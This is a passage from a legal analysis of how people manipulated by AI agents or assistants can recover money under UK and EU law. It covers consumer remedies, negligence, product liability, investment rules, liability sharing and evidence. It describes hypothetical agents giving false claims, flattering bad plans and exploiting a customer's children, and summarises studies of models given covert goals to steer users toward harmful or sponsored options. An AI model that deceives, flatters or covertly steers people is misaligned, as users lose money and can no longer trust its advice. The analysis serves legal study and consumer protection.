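| 100% discount, if it was very serious | £4,000 | He keeps it |
| Damages for travel | £120 on top of either remedy | No effect |

To unwind the contract, he has to reject the course within 90 days, normally counted from the day the service begins. If his lessons start on 1 March, the last day is 29 May. He must also reject it before the company has finished providing the course.

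An important advantage of unwinding over rescission for misrepresentation is that the customer gets the full £4,000, with no deduction for the lessons he has had. The refund can be smaller for products that a business supplies continuously, such as gas or electricity. The company might argue that this exception covers weekly lessons over several months, so he should reject the course as soon as he learns the truth.

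If he misses the deadline or wants to keep the course, he can ask for a discount. The court chooses the band based on how the trader behaved, how the practice affected the customer and how much time has passed. It might choose 50% if the company had tested its agent carefully and corrected the false placement rate within days, or 75% if managers had ignored complaints about it. If the course was worth £1,500, he would get £2,000 or £3,000, compared with £2,500 under the usual measure of damages for misrepresentation.

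The fixed bands don't apply to a purchase above £5,000 if the practice made the customer pay more than the market price. The discount is then the difference between the two prices. For example, a customer who paid £6,000 for a course with a market price of £1,500 would get back £4,500.

Damages cover other losses that were reasonably foreseeable, and can include compensation for distress. The company has a defence to damages if it took all reasonable precautions and the practice resulted from a mistake, an accident, another person's actions or something else beyond its control. This could apply if the model generated a false placement rate despite thorough testing. The defence doesn't apply to unwinding or discounts, so even a careful company has to refund the price.

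This division of the loss seems fair. The company received the £4,000 because of what its agent said, and it can return that money without anyone deciding whether it was at fault. Whether the company took enough care matters only when the customer asks for more than he paid.

### What private claims don't cover

*The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008* exclude most regulated financial services from private redress, though they cover some credit tied to a particular purchase. If an authorised investment firm's AI agent had manipulated the victim in Case 1 into buying a real but unsuitable investment for £4,000, she couldn't have unwound the contract or claimed a discount under Part 4A. She would have had to complain to the firm and then, if necessary, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

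Because this exclusion leaves her without redress under Part 4A, she could still claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 if the agent had misrepresented the investment.

Part 4A also excludes most sales of land, and it gives no rights to businesses. The microbusiness in Case 4 counts as a consumer under the reimbursement requirement, but not under Part 4A.

### Why Case 3 may fall outside the rules

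The user in Case 3 bought her stock for a business. The Act protects individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their business, so she was probably not a consumer when she placed the order, even though she was only starting out. The supplier also did nothing unfair.

She could complain about the company behind the assistant instead, but the Act only covers conduct related to promoting or supplying a product. The assistant praised her plan but did not promote anyone's stock, so its several weeks of flattery may not count as a commercial practice relating to the stock. If it had recommended one supplier in return for a hidden commission, the company would have been promoting that supplier's product.

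Her best argument is that the assistant is itself a product. If she paid for it, the company may have misled her about what she was buying. For example, advertising the assistant as an honest critic of business plans could be a misleading action if the company's own tests showed that the assistant usually praised bad ones. In its statement on Muse, the CMA said suppliers must present agents in a way that matches how they work in practice, and the same principle should apply to an assistant that only gives advice.

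A refund of the subscription would return very little. To recover the £4,000, she would have to claim damages and show that the loss was a reasonably foreseeable result of the misleading advert. She would also have to prove that the advert was a significant factor in her decision to subscribe, and that she subscribed mainly for personal use. Personal use would be difficult to prove if she wanted the assistant for business advice. If she used a free version, she may not have the kind of contract or payment that Part 4A requires.

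This claim could succeed in unusual cases, but its success depends more on what the company advertised than on what the assistant told her. If the company advertised only a general-purpose assistant, she probably has no claim under consumer law, however badly the assistant distorted her judgement.

### The position in the EU

The EU's AI Act could in principle apply to Case 3, because its ban on manipulative AI doesn't depend on a sale. The ban took effect in February 2025 and covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

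Financial harm can count, but it is uncertain whether a loss of £4,000 would be significant. It might be for someone who lost all her savings, but less so for someone wealthy. The company would also argue that excessive praise isn't a purposefully manipulative technique. If the company lost, it could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, but the AI Act would not give the user a refund.

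On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the EU's current directive on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would ban traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also let the Commission investigate some widespread breaches itself and fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

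The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including a training company with a website. It is less clear how it would apply to what an agent says in conversation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list AI agents among the subjects that need further study.

The proposal may also protect fewer vulnerable people than UK law. It would require a misfortune or circumstance to be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, whereas the UK has dropped its requirement to consider how serious a misfortune was. The proposal also doesn't help anyone who has already lost money, because the European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

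## Claiming from the company that built or ran the AI, and sharing the loss

The user in Case 3 can't recover her £4,000 from her bank or the supplier, and consumer law probably won't help her. Her remaining option is to claim from the company behind the assistant. Because the company never received the money, she needs damages, and for that she must show that it broke its contract with her or breached a duty that covers lost money.

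### The contract for the assistant

A contract will often allocate liability between the user and the provider of an AI tool, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, so the user should start with the terms she accepted when she signed up.

If she subscribed as a consumer, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 adds terms to her contract. A business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill. A business that sells digital content, such as an app, must make sure it is of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. An AI assistant could fall into either category. The Act doesn't let a business limit its liability for poor digital content at all, but it lets a service provider cap its liability at the price the consumer paid, if the cap is fair.

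AI companies' standard terms often cap liability at the fees the user paid over the previous six or twelve months, or about $100, whichever is greater. The user in Case 3 paid £20 a month for three months, so a cap based on her fees would allow her £60. The company would argue that users can't expect a £20 subscription to insure every decision they make, and that it couldn't offer the service at that price without the cap. She would argue that she couldn't negotiate the terms, and that the cap removes almost all of the company's responsibility for its own carelessness. A court might accept the cap for a general-purpose assistant. It would have more reason to reject the cap if the company had sold the assistant as a business adviser, because she would then have lost her money by using it for the purpose the company advertised.

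If she subscribed mainly for business, she would have to rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which requires a company's standard limits on liability to be reasonable. If she used a free version, she may have no contract to sue on.

Even without a cap, she has to prove that the company fell short, and a single reply praising a bad plan may be only a mistake. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the company knew of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch. Similar test notes about her assistant would be good evidence. But a £4,000 claim normally goes to the small claims track, where the winner recovers very little of their legal costs and no more than £750 for an expert, so few people would pay a specialist to examine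 a company's testing.

### Negligent advice

English law is reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from injury or property damage. The main exception comes from Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client collapsed and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency's claim still failed, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

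This duty covers advice as well as facts, so "Your plan is ready, order the stock" could be enough for the user in Case 3, even without a false statement. The duty can also apply when the adviser doesn't charge. In Chaudhry v Prabhakar (1988), a woman asked a friend who knew something about cars to find her a second-hand one, and he recommended a car that turned out to have been in a serious accident. The Court of Appeal held him liable. However, his lawyers had conceded that he owed her a duty, and one of the three judges doubted that they should have.

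She first has to show that the company took responsibility for the advice. The company will say that it offered a tool for millions of people and knew nothing of her plan, but she can point to how it described the assistant. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in a magazine for barristers, suggests that a company which markets an "intelligent assistant" arguably has to provide information and advice to the level of a human secretary. That standard is of limited help to her, because a good secretary gets the supplier's address right, but few people would expect one to judge whether a business will survive. By contrast, a company that advertises "your expert business coach" has promised much more than secretarial help.

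The scope of the duty also limits what she can recover. Suppose the assistant wrongly told her that demand for her product was growing by 20% a year, and she asked it for nothing else. A court would ask what that information was for, and would normally award only the loss that resulted from the information being wrong. If her business would have failed anyway because her rent was too high, she may get nothing. If the company had undertaken to advise her on whether to go ahead, its duty could cover the whole loss.

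Her reliance on the assistant must also have been reasonable. In NRAM v Steel (2018), a solicitor wrongly told a lender that its borrower was repaying a loan in full, and the lender released its security without looking at its own file. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because a lender that could easily check the facts wasn't entitled to rely on the other side's solicitor. The rule for misrepresentation is more generous to claimants, because it is no defence that they could have checked. The user in Case 3 may have known more about her savings and costs than the assistant did, and the company would argue that she should have done the calculations herself. Her claim is stronger on matters she couldn't easily check, such as the size of the market.

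### Warnings that the assistant may be wrong

The bank in Hedley Byrne escaped liability through a two-word disclaimer, so an AI company will rely on its own warnings. Patchett v Swimming Pool & Allied Trades Association (2009) would help it. A couple chose a pool builder after reading on a trade association's website that the association checked its members. The builder became insolvent before finishing the pool. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the association owed the couple no duty, partly because the site told readers to ask for an information pack and the couple hadn't done so.

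However, a warning protects the company only if it is fair to a consumer or reasonable towards a business. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, because he knew she would probably depend on his valuation and it would have been expensive for her to get another. An AI company that knows people use its assistant instead of paying for advice is in a somewhat similar position. Unlike the company, though, the surveyor had inspected one house for one buyer and could insure against a known risk.

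Counsel argues that contractual terms and fixed warnings are too limited to define a provider's duty on their own. That seems right when the conversation contradicts the warning. If a line at the bottom of the screen says that the assistant can make mistakes, but the assistant tells a user that her plan is as safe as any it has seen, the company has given her both a general warning and a conflicting assurance about her own plan.

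Notices may not make people more careful. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, refers to growing evidence that labels identifying a chatbot as AI deepen users' trust in it. Those labels have a different purpose from warnings about mistakes, and Krook focuses mainly on therapy chatbots. Still, a company that wants to rely on a warning should test whether people act on it.

The user in Case 3 would probably lose a negligence claim over a general-purpose assistant with clear warnings. She would have a real chance if the company had sold the assistant for business advice, knew that it praised poor plans, and did nothing to fix this.

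### If one company built the model and another ran the assistant

Many assistants run on a model developed by a different company from the one that deploys them. The deployer is then the more obvious defendant, because its name is on the product and it has a contract with the user. A developer that has never dealt with the user can more easily deny that it took responsibility for what the assistant told her.

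Under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, developers could still be liable in some cases. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* picks out two of the statement's findings as surprising. A company that keeps updating an application may assume a duty of care by doing so, and a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger". Neither finding removes the obstacle to recovering pure economic loss. It would also be a large step to extend the idea of a "source of danger" from an unsafe machine to an assistant that is too encouraging.

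According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce also thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless it was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. The victim in Case 1 therefore has little prospect of recovering her loss from the developer whose model the criminals used. She might have a stronger claim if the developer had received repeated reports about that chatbot and left it running.

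In Case 4, the agent paid the wrong account without anyone approving the payment. Pinsent Masons take the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That reading favours the owner on who was responsible, but he too has lost only money, so his best route is again his contract with whoever supplied the agent. He should look in it for a promise about security, or about paying only the payees he had approved.

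### Why product liability doesn't cover lost money

Product liability looks attractive because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer has to pay for three kinds of damage caused by a defect in its product: death, personal injury, and damage to private property above £275 (EM Law, 2025).

The user in Case 3 can't claim under the Act for the £4,000 the AI assistant persuaded her to spend, for two reasons. The Act covers goods, and the taskforce thinks it probably matters for AI only when a company builds the AI into a physical product, such as a household appliance. The Act also requires injury or property damage, and she suffered neither. If a robot with the same software had knocked over a candle and burned £4,000 worth of her furniture, she could have claimed without proving fault.

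The usual justification for limiting claims for purely financial loss is that such losses spread much further than physical ones. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1972), builders cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on four more batches it couldn't melt during the power cut. If it had allowed that claim, every business on the same cable might have sued for lost profits. An AI model that millions of people consult could cause losses on a larger scale. But the argument is weaker for an AI assistant, because the company knows who its users are and the assistant speaks to each of them directly.

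The EU has dealt with only one of the two obstacles. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that it treats software and AI as products. The Directive also presumes a defect in some situations, such as when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant information or the product obviously malfunctions. That presumption would be very useful to someone who can't see inside a model. However, the Directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Its recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss.

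A second difficulty is that bad advice may not be a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice hurt her foot. The court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and not part of the physical paper. The new Directive likewise says that information isn't a product. The user in Case 3 would answer that a newspaper only carries what a columnist wrote, while an assistant produces its answers because of how a company trained it, so if the training rewarded agreement with the user, the fault lies in the software. That is a good argument, but someone who has lost only money can't use it, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

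The result may be different if the AI also makes the person ill. Hannah Madden, who is suing OpenAI in California, alleges both debts and psychiatric care. If a claimant under the Directive could prove that a chatbot caused a recognised psychological illness that made her overspend, her debts would result from an injury and wouldn't be pure economic loss. A claimant who spent the money before becoming ill would still have trouble recovering it.

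### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, began reviewing these rules in December 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) record concerns from lawyers, industry, consumer groups and insurers, and note that insurers need clear rules to price the risks of new technology.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* summarises the provisional proposals that the Commission published on 8 October 2026. The definition of "product" would include software and AI systems, even when they are supplied only online. Online marketplaces could also be liable. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, a court could presume that a product is defective unless the producer shows otherwise. The Commission also proposes compensation for lost or corrupted data and a new framework for psychiatric harm.

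These changes would help people injured by a chatbot. But none of the key proposals would cover pure economic loss, so the user in Case 3 would still have no claim, even though her assistant would count as a product. The consultation is open for responses until 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law.

### When a chatbot gives regulated investment advice

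Different rules apply if the assistant recommends an investment. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business needs authorisation to advise people in the UK on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, such as shares in a named company. The goods in Case 3 aren't an investment in this sense. Suppose instead that the assistant had persuaded her to put the £4,000 into shares.

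| What the assistant tells her | Is it likely to be regulated advice? |
|---|---|
| "Funds that track an index usually charge less than managed funds" | No, because it names no particular investment |
| "Shares in this company closed at £3.10 yesterday" | No, because it gives a fact and no opinion |
| "Of the two funds you mention, the second is better for you" | Yes |
| "Buy shares in this company before the results come out" | Yes, even if it tells every user the same |

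Facts can also amount to advice if the context gives them the force of a recommendation. An assistant that answers "should I buy?" with five pieces of good news and none of the bad could be giving advice without saying yes. This rule covers some of the manipulation by true statements that the law of misrepresentation does not cover.

The company can't avoid the rules just by saying that a machine gave the advice, because the company provides the service. A foreign company may have a better defence. The rules exempt some advice by businesses with no permanent UK base if the customer approached the business first and the business did nothing unlawful to attract the customer. A user who opens a chatbot and asks about shares has arguably approached the company first.

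If no exemption applies, an unauthorised adviser commits a criminal offence unless it can show that it took all reasonable precautions. The user can also treat her contract with it as unenforceable, but she then recovers only what she paid under it, plus compensation for any loss from having parted with that money. Again, she would get back £60. The Financial Ombudsman Service generally can't help with a complaint about an unauthorised firm. The FCA can ask a court to order the company to compensate people who lost money, but a single user can't require it to do so.

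More surprisingly, the authorised business that sold the investment can also bear the loss. In Adams v Options (2021), an unauthorised firm in Spain persuaded a man to move his pension to an authorised provider and invest it in storage units, which did badly. The provider had given him no advice, but the Court of Appeal let him undo his contract with it because the Spanish firm's unlawful advice had led him to make the contract. If an unauthorised chatbot talked a user into buying shares, she could try the same argument against her broker.

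The broker could ask the court to enforce the contract anyway, if that would be just and equitable. It would have a much stronger case than the pension provider, which had regularly taken business from the Spanish firm. The broker would probably keep its contract if it knew nothing of the chatbot, but might not if it had seen the chatbot recommend shares and then let it send orders straight to its trading system. Brokers that connect their systems to AI assistants should check the output of those assistants.

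### What American courts have decided

In the best-known American ruling, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024.

The judge held that Garcia could argue that the company owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She also wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. These early rulings decided only whether claims could go ahead, and the case produced no verdict because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

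A Georgia court was more sympathetic to the developer in Walters v OpenAI, also in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was being sued for embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it and never published it. The court rejected the defamation claim because a reasonable reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, and because he had suffered no loss.

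Neither ruling binds an English court, and neither concerns money that a chatbot persuaded someone to spend. American product liability law also restricts claims for purely financial losses, so even a court that followed Judge Conway might reject the claim of the user in Case 3. Her distinction between the app's design and the ideas in it is still useful. A claimant who objects to the design, for example by arguing that the company trained the assistant to agree with them, has a better chance than one who argues that the assistant gave them a bad idea.

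### When the user was careless too

In Case 3, one company ran the business coaching assistant on another company's model. Suppose a court finds that both companies owed the user a duty and were negligent, and her claim succeeds. This assumes a lot in her favour, but it lets us examine how a court would divide the loss.

The companies would argue that she was careless too. Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, the court can reduce her damages by whatever share it thinks just and equitable, considering how blameworthy each side was and how much each contributed to the loss. This is more flexible than the consumer standard of caution for bank refunds, under which a customer's carelessness either has no effect on the refund or can rule it out entirely.

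Courts have found that a claimant relied on advice reasonably enough to win and was still at fault. In Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways (1999), a valuer was negligent in valuing a house, and the lender was entitled to rely on the figure. But the lender lost 20% of its claim because it had lent too large a share of that figure without checking the borrower's income. The user in Case 3 might likewise have been entitled to believe what the coach said about the market, but careless to spend all her money on a first order when a trial order for £400 would have shown whether anything sold.

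A court should be cautious about blaming the user for carelessness that the assistant caused. If she wanted to place a small order and the assistant persuaded her to place a large one, the company can hardly blame her for the size of the order. If the assistant told her twice to see an accountant and she didn't, she bears more of the blame.

A defendant who lied to her can't claim this reduction. In Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping (2002), the House of Lords confirmed that contributory negligence is no defence to deceit. If the deployer had told its assistant to call every plan a likely success, knowing this to be false, she could recover the full £4,000 from the deployer.

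In a contract claim, the court can reduce her damages if the company broke a duty to take care that it also owed her in negligence, but not if it broke a strict promise, such as that the digital content would match its description. If she lost £4,000 and was 25% at fault, the difference is £1,000, so it is worth pleading both breaches.

### Dividing the rest between the companies

If the court finds her 25% at fault, she bears £1,000 and can recover £3,000. Because the deployer and the developer are both liable for the same damage, she can claim the whole £3,000 from either, without having to work out which company's mistake mattered more.

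The company that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. It normally has two years from the judgment or the agreement to pay. The court again decides what is just and equitable. It might put 60% on the deployer, which had advertised the assistant as a coach and could read the chats, and 40% on the developer, whose training had made the model too agreeable. The deployer would then bear £1,800 and the developer £1,200.

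The contract between the companies can change this. A developer may require every business that uses its model to give it an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses. It may also cap the total it will pay them. The table shows how some common arrangements and other facts affect the result.

| Situation | User bears | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's division, with no special terms | £1,000 | £1,800 | £1,200 |
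| The deployer has indemnified the developer | £1,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| The developer has indemnified the deployer | £1,000 | £0 | £3,000 |
| The deployer agreed that the developer would contribute no more than £500 | £1,000 | £2,500 | £500 |
| The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing | £1,000 | £0 | £3,000 |
| The deployer's terms validly cap its liability to the user at £60 | £1,000 | £60 | £2,940 |
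| The deployer deceived the user, and the developer isn't liable | £0 | £4,000 | £0 |

Under the 1978 Act, a company can't be made to contribute more than it could have owed the user, so the £60 cap on the deployer's liability to the user also limits what the developer can recover from the deployer. A developer should therefore read its deployers' terms for users, and may want those terms to protect the developer as well. If they do, and the cap is fair, the user gets almost nothing from either company.

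An indemnity leaves the user's own claim unchanged but affects who has a reason to prevent the next loss. If the deployer pays everything, the developer saves no money by training a less flattering model, and the deployer can't retrain it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Developers can reply that they don't know what each deployer will do with a model, and that a deployer which calls a general-purpose model an expert coach has created the risk itself. Both points have some force, which is a reason to let a court, rather than the developer's standard terms, decide how to split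 the loss. At present a deployer can challenge those terms only by arguing that they are unreasonable under the 1977 Act.

### No compensation twice for the same loss

The user can't recover more than she lost, however many claims she has. If she sells the goods for £1,000, her loss is £3,000. With the same percentages, she would bear £750 of that, the deployer £1,350 and the developer £900.

A refund from someone else also reduces the amount a person can claim. If the victim in Case 1 gets £3,900 from her bank under the reimbursement requirement, she has only £100 left to claim from anyone. If the customer in Case 2 gets his £4,000 back from the training company, he can't claim the price again from the company that supplied its agent. A claims handler should ask early whether the customer has made any other claim, and record what each payment was for.

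Settling with one company can end the user's claim against the other. If the developer in Case 3 offers the user £1,000 to settle, and the agreement treats this as full payment for her loss, she may also give up her claim against the deployer for the other £2,000. She should insist that the agreement says the payment covers only part of her loss and that she keeps her claims against everyone else. The developer will probably want her to promise not to sue the deployer, because if she did, the deployer could demand a contribution from the developer. She should ask for more money in return for that promise.

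## Proving that the AI manipulated the user and changed the decision

To make the deployer or developer pay, a user normally has to prove that the AI manipulated them and that this affected their decision. In a civil case, each has to be more likely than not. A court can often tell from the chat log whether the AI manipulated the user. The effect on the decision is much harder to prove, because nobody can see what the user would have done after a different conversation.

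### What to collect and who has it

| Evidence | Who holds it | How to get it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, with dates | User, deployer | Export it, and make a subject access request | What the AI said, and when the user changed their mind |
| The AI's stored notes about the user | Deployer | Subject access request | Whether it had identified a weakness |
| System instructions | Deployer | Letter of claim, then a court order | Whether the AI had a goal the user didn't know about |
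| Ranking rules, commissions and sales targets | Deployer, counterparty | Letter of claim, then a court order | Who gained from the decision |
| Test results and records of changes | Deployer, developer | Letter of claim, then a court order | What the company knew |
| Similar complaints | Deployer, regulators, other users | Ask the company; search reviews and published ombudsman decisions | Whether this was a one-off |
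| The user's earlier plans | User, friends, bank | Old messages, searches, budgets and statements | What the user would have done anyway |

A subject access request is a request for the personal data a company holds about someone. Under UK data-protection law, the company must normally answer within a month, free of charge. The answer should include the chat and any conclusions the system drew about the user, such as a note that he responds to mentions of his children. It probably won't include the system instructions, which are the deployer's standing directions to the model, because they aren't about him. Only individuals can make these requests, so if the microbusiness in Case 4 is a company, it will have to ask for its records under its contract.

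The letter of claim should name specific documents, such as the system instructions in force on 3 March and any sales target for the course, because a company can more easily refuse a request for "everything about your AI". The letter should also ask the company to keep the logs and the version of the model. The usual rules on disclosure don't apply on the small claims track, so the user should ask the judge for a special direction to produce the documents. If the company has them and still withholds them, the judge may draw conclusions from that.

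The Financial Ombudsman Service can demand information from the bank in Case 1, but not from an AI company that isn't a party to the complaint.

### Why running the prompt again proves little

Checking a complaint by typing the user's messages into the same assistant again produces weak evidence for either side. A language model can answer the same messages differently each time, the company may have changed the model since, and a new session lacks any information the assistant had stored about the user.

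An AI's answer to a question asked on its own can be a poor guide to the advice it gives in a conversation, because the user also influences that advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and let some of them discuss with ChatGPT-5.5 how much to give to a malaria charity if they won. When the researchers put the question to the model directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In live chats, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to what human advisers suggested, because it accommodated the user's point of view.

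Small technical choices can also change the result. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which chatbots recommended sponsored flights that cost about twice as much as the alternative. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas the earlier results implied about 71%. The researchers think this is most likely because the model offered under that name had changed. One wrong setting in the program that graded the answers also made the rate appear to be 4.7%, when the researchers expected about 65%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average rate across ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, so a company that slightly rewords the user's question may get a much less incriminating result.

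A rerun is stronger evidence if the deployer has kept the same model, instructions and stored notes. An expert can then feed in the real conversation up to the disputed message and generate the reply several hundred times. If the agent in Case 2 mentions the customer's children in 80% of its replies to a refusal, the original message probably wasn't a chance result. But this is only evidence of how the agent behaves, and the customer might have signed up anyway.

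### A steered model against static cards

Experiments can measure how a manipulative AI affects decisions by comparing people who talked to it with similar people who didn't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

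In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- People in the control group read static cards that favoured one of the funds.
- Others chatted with a model that had a covert goal of promoting one fund, but had instructions not to deceive them.
- The rest chatted with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

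Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then divided the money again and could keep a small bonus (£1 in the UK) or stake it on their strategy.

The percentages below come from the paper's raw counts. The figures in brackets are its odds ratios, which compare each chat group with the people who read cards.

| Outcome | Static cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative techniques |
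|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much more money into the fund they already preferred | 16.8% | 41.7% (3.53) | 49.1% (4.76) |
| Switched to the fund they were steered towards | 35.2% | 62.3% (3.05) | 65.1% (3.44) |
| Asked to speak to a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% (1.16) | 19.7% (1.20) |
| Staked some of their bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% (1.38) | 62.3% (1.52) |

An odds ratio of 3.44 means that the odds of switching funds more than tripled, but the share of people who switched less than doubled, from 35.2% to 65.1%. A claimant's lawyer would therefore be wrong to tell a judge that manipulation "more than tripled" the chance of switching.

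The effect on imaginary money was also much larger than the effect on the bonus, the closest thing in the study to a real financial loss. The difference in requests for an adviser was too small to rule out chance. The results varied by subject and country. In the health studies, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

### Why manipulative messages in a log don't prove causation

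Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, in the public-policy chats. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two groups of users did not differ significantly in how many changed their views or acted on them. People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

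A claims handler therefore can't count the guilt trips in a log and treat the total as a measure of causation. The count itself is also unreliable. In the study, another language model identified the cues. It agreed with expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a harder set.

### A trial with harmful options

In the finance studies, neither fund was necessarily a bad choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included harmful options. The study gave 233 people three hypothetical problems each. About half the participants got financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the rest got emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend.

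Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated all four options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help the user. One manipulative agent had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good one. A second manipulative agent had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics.

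In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the manipulative agent, compared with 28.3% after talking to the neutral one. Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics made no significant difference (59.6%). A hidden goal was enough to change people's choices, so the system instructions are especially valuable evidence, and the user doesn't need to find sophisticated psychological tactics in the log.

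Most participants found the agents that misled them helpful. Among those with financial problems, 86.8% said this of the manipulative agent and 78.9% of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Only 13.2% and 28.9% respectively mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. This suggests that a customer's thanks and five-star rating, which a company will often cite, are poor proof that he chose freely.

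### Sponsored recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary shopping. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

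| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Again, the instruction to persuade accounted for most of the effect, and the chat format alone had little. Outright fabrication was rare. Warnings about the other books and dull descriptions of them best predicted a sponsored choice. Someone reading the log in Case 2 should therefore check what the agent said about cheaper courses as well as how it praised its own course.

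The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. More specific disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a UK experiment from July in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants saw its actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to conceal its aim. The experiment measured opinions, not purchases, but it suggests that a company can't assume a "Sponsored" label cancelled out the effect of its agent's sales pitch.

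This is harder to apply to Case 3, where nobody told the assistant to sell anything. In the £97 lottery experiment, the chatbot also had no instruction to manipulate. Participants found it more convincing than human advisers, but their donations didn't differ significantly from those of people who got human advice or none. The company behind the assistant would rely on that result. The user could reply that those chats lasted about four minutes, while hers went on for weeks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report* that recent research suggests people find AI content more persuasive after longer and more personal interactions. They also say that evidence of AI manipulation outside the laboratory is limited.

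### Calculating the probability that manipulation caused the choice

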